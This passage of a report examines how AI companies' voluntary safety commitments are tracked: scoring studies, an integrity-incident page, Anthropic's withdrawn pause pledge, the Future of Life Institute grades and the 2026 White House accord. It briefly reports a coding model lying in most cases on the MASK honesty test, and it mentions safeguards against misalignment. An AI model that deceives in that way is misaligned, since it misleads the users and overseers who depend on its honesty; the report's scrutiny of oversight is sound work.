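The main limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge is that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any evidence. A company that scored zero for an insider-threat programme may therefore still have one. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to tell the public what they did, and a company might have good reasons to stay silent about the others. Details of its security could help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it told a government or another company.

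The study still argues that it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and the companies have said they support transparency. It adds that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences. It cites as a good example a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

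The scores can also be too high. The authors generally accepted a company's own account of its actions, which they could not check, and a point does not show that the company did the work well. They did reject some claims. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the authors wanted evidence that it had shared more than it made public. They also rejected Salesforce's bug bounty because the company did not specify that it covered its AI systems.

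The authors make three recommendations to governments that seek such promises in future:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. A sentence on whether bounties must cover jailbreaks would have settled much of the dispute about them.
- **Fit the promise to the company.** Governments should write commitments for particular companies or for a particular role in the supply chain, such as developing models. The authors point to the 2024 White House commitments on sexual abuse imagery, which give Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.
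- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each commitment. The report should also make clear what they changed because of the promise, since a company may get credit for something it would have done anyway.

The last recommendation would do the most to reduce companies' silence, because failing to publish a report would itself break a commitment. But outsiders would still need a way to check any reports that companies write themselves, particularly on security, where a company can't publish all of its evidence.

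## Where tracking commitments misleads

In the study by Wang and colleagues, a company lost points if it published nothing. But a company that has promised nothing can't appear on a list of broken promises, so silence helps it there. Stein-Perlman ran into this problem in July 2024, when he launched his page of integrity incidents.

### Companies that promise more have more to break

A reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the page's section on Google DeepMind was, and asked how much to conclude from that. Stein-Perlman answered that the reader could conclude a bit, but he had some reservations. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and people in his circles heard a lot about Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also talked about safety and made commitments more than other companies did, which he thought was good but gave them more chances to be caught falling short. He knew of no incidents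 at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because xAI never talked about safety, and he warned readers not to infer that it was trustworthy.

He originally wanted the page to compare the companies overall, but gave up because he had little confidence in such judgments. He did give DeepMind a little credit for mostly not having been caught lying or breaking promises.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which Stein-Perlman thought was plausibly the best model available. As far as he knew, the company had not tested it for dangerous capabilities. Its safety policy was still a draft from February, which xAI had said it would update within three months. He wrote that he rarely criticised xAI because it did so little on safety that he had little to write about.

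DeepMind and xAI therefore both looked good on a list of incidents. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which outside experts graded nine companies, ranked DeepMind third with a C and xAI seventh with an F. The grades are two years newer than the page, but such a wide gap suggests the number of recorded incidents is a poor guide to safety.

If a tracker counted the promises a company has kept as well as those it has broken, a company could improve its record by making easy promises, such as to support research on cancer. A fixed list of questions, like the one Wang and colleagues used, works better, but it has to be applied to the right companies. They scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so xAI has no score.

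### Shaming companies can discourage clear promises

Adam Zerner, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, saw a post accusing Anthropic of quietly backing away from its safety commitments. He wondered whether a watchdog should run something like a wall of shame, so that breaking a promise would hurt companies more. Stein-Perlman replied that he tracked such things but was not loudly proclaiming them, and that he was interested in advising, or maybe hiring, someone who would.

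He also worried that a wall of shame punishes only companies that made a promise clear enough to break, which discourages companies from making clear promises. He thought a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any.

Zerner then suggested a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing companies should do. A cell would be black if the company had never said it would do the thing, orange if it had said so but wasn't doing it, and green if it was doing it. Suppose one company promises ten measures and carries out seven, while another promises none and carries out none. A wall of shame would list the first company three times and the second not at all. In Zerner's table, the first would have seven green cells and three orange ones, and the second would have ten black ones.

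Stein-Perlman called this progress, but he thought anyone who tried it would find that almost all commitments were too weak or vague and that companies' promises were not standardised. He added that it is easy to talk about the future, so one should focus on something other than commitments. The orange cells illustrate his point, since a company could fill its column with them by issuing a press release. A broken promise would also look the same as one that wasn't due yet. A fourth colour could separate the two, but it would bring back some of the shame that Zerner's table was meant to avoid.

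Anthropic's response to California's Senate Bill 53 suggests that companies promise less when a promise can be enforced. The law requires frontier companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Model Republic reports that Anthropic did not submit its existing safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet this requirement. Just before the law took effect, the company published a thinner, vaguer document that defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore remained voluntary.

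### A company can comply and still be unsafe

Stein-Perlman worried less about clear violations than about policies so weak, vague or opaque that a company could claim to comply while being unsafe. He therefore called tracking compliance overrated compared with asking how well a company is doing on safety.

In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Model Republic, that rating should have triggered a requirement in OpenAI's safety policy for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way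 to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it complied with a rule that depends on something it can't reliably measure. Otherwise, it broke its policy, as the critics say. Settling which is true wouldn't show how dangerous the model was.

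Still, tracking compliance can catch things that a broad judgment about safety would miss. In August 2025, xAI published a fuller policy under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could compare the two numbers without access to xAI or a view on how dangerous its models were.

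Assessing safety directly is harder because companies disclose so little. For example, the Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights. Tracking also shows where a promise is weakly worded, as Stein-Perlman found with the bug bounties. Some laws now require companies to follow their own policies, so a record of violations could help a regulator. A clear violation is therefore worth knowing about, but compliance is only weak evidence of safety.

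One remedy for vague policies is to have someone outside the companies write the standards. Model Republic points to American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal regulator supervises it. Dean Ball, a critic of prescriptive rules, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a system, not yet in place, in which governments set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

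### Is a withdrawn promise a broken one?

A company can also rewrite a commitment before it has to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that, in that situation, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

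Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains a safety roadmap, risk reports, provisions for external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Model Republic quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors continued. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made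 unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

His argument is serious, because a strict promise can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it. But it also supports having someone else run the tests, which would have let Anthropic keep the promise.

Karnofsky also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had specifically said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it would be unable to act on a later change of mind.

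Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had encouraged this impression. One wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Another accepted that the text had always allowed revisions but called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely shared this view.

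Anthropic probably kept the letter of its promise, if none of its models had already reached the point where it had to pause. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic ran most of the relevant tests. But the critics have the better case that Anthropic broke the spirit of the promise. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it should hold even when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because of that expense.

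A tracker could handle such cases by recording a promise as withdrawn, with the date and the old text, instead of as kept or broken. It should also note whether the company announced the change, as Anthropic did. Keeping the old text matters because policies change often. The changelog in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026, the last published five weeks after version 3.0.

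Rewriting its own policy does not release Anthropic from its Seoul promise to hold back models whose risks exceed its thresholds. But Anthropic sets those thresholds itself, so it may be able to comply with both the promise and the rewritten policy.

### The July 2026 assessment

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's policy now lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments that earlier versions of its policy contained. The assessment gives less detail about Meta. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". All four companies had published fuller policies, so a fuller policy doesn't necessarily contain a stronger promise.

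The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to governance. It used public documents, press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say about themselves.

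Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers have the weights and can therefore build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone.

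Mistral's objection may have some merit as a criticism of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety policy. Mistral promised one in Seoul, and Meta has published such a policy despite releasing the weights of many models. Neither objection weakens the finding that companies backed away from commitments to pause by much, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

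According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if companies in several countries, including China, stop together on verifiable terms. This resembles the conditional promise that Stein-Perlman recommended in 2024, but the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

### What to check now that the tracker is out of date

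AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, so anything on it about Anthropic's policy predates the removal of the pause commitment. Even in his exchange with Zerner, Stein-Perlman said he had no up-to-date page on companies backing away from their commitments. Other sites can make the tracker look more current than it is. In January 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Corporate AI Safety Responses* still listed it as monitoring compliance.

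The old page is still useful for finding the wording of earlier promises, but a reader in late 2026 would also need to check whether the company has changed its policy, whether a law now covers the same issue, and what the company has done since. Several organisations cover parts of this work, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group that runs a tracker called Watchtower, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates the quality of companies' safety policies.

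| Who tracks | What they cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Changes to safety policies and apparent violations | Its verdicts depend on its reading of disputed wording |
| METR | Which Seoul signatories have published a safety policy | It lists policies without judging whether companies follow them |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, twice a year | It leaves out Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others |
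| SaferAI | The quality of published safety policies | A good policy may not be followed |

The 2023 White House commitments are harder to track. The institute's indicators include the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, and the evidence in the study by Wang and colleagues ends in December 2024. To find out whether a company still keeps its promise on bug bounties, for example, a reader has to look up the bounty's current rules.

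The institute's use of AI Lab Watch shows how to work with an outdated source. It started with the site's record of companies' safety research, then added research published since the last update and companies the site had not covered.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reports from December name SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'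 safety commitments* (Duball) says the United States would keep relying on self-regulation.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. The table adds what an outsider could check and what the reported terms don't specify.

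| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider can check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team | The team's powers, and whether an existing team counts |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor | What the auditor can see, and when the audit must finish |
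| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whatever the company publishes | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

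The deadlines make the accord easier to track than the 2023 commitments, but mostly for steps a company can complete with an announcement. The internal team would be a real change at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but companies that already have such teams could comply by pointing to them. A company that says only that it aims to hold a board meeting by a certain date can miss the date without violating its commitment.

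The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This aim is more specific than those of most of the 2023 commitments, but the companies have until a month after the auditor's hiring date to settle their minimum standards. Model Republic had warned that an audit achieves little if the standards lack substance, and the companies appear to be writing these standards themselves.

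The promise to hire auditors partly fills a gap that Stein-Perlman identified in 2024. But he wanted auditors to comment publicly, and the reported terms don't require them to publish anything, so a company could meet the December deadline without the public learning what its auditor found.
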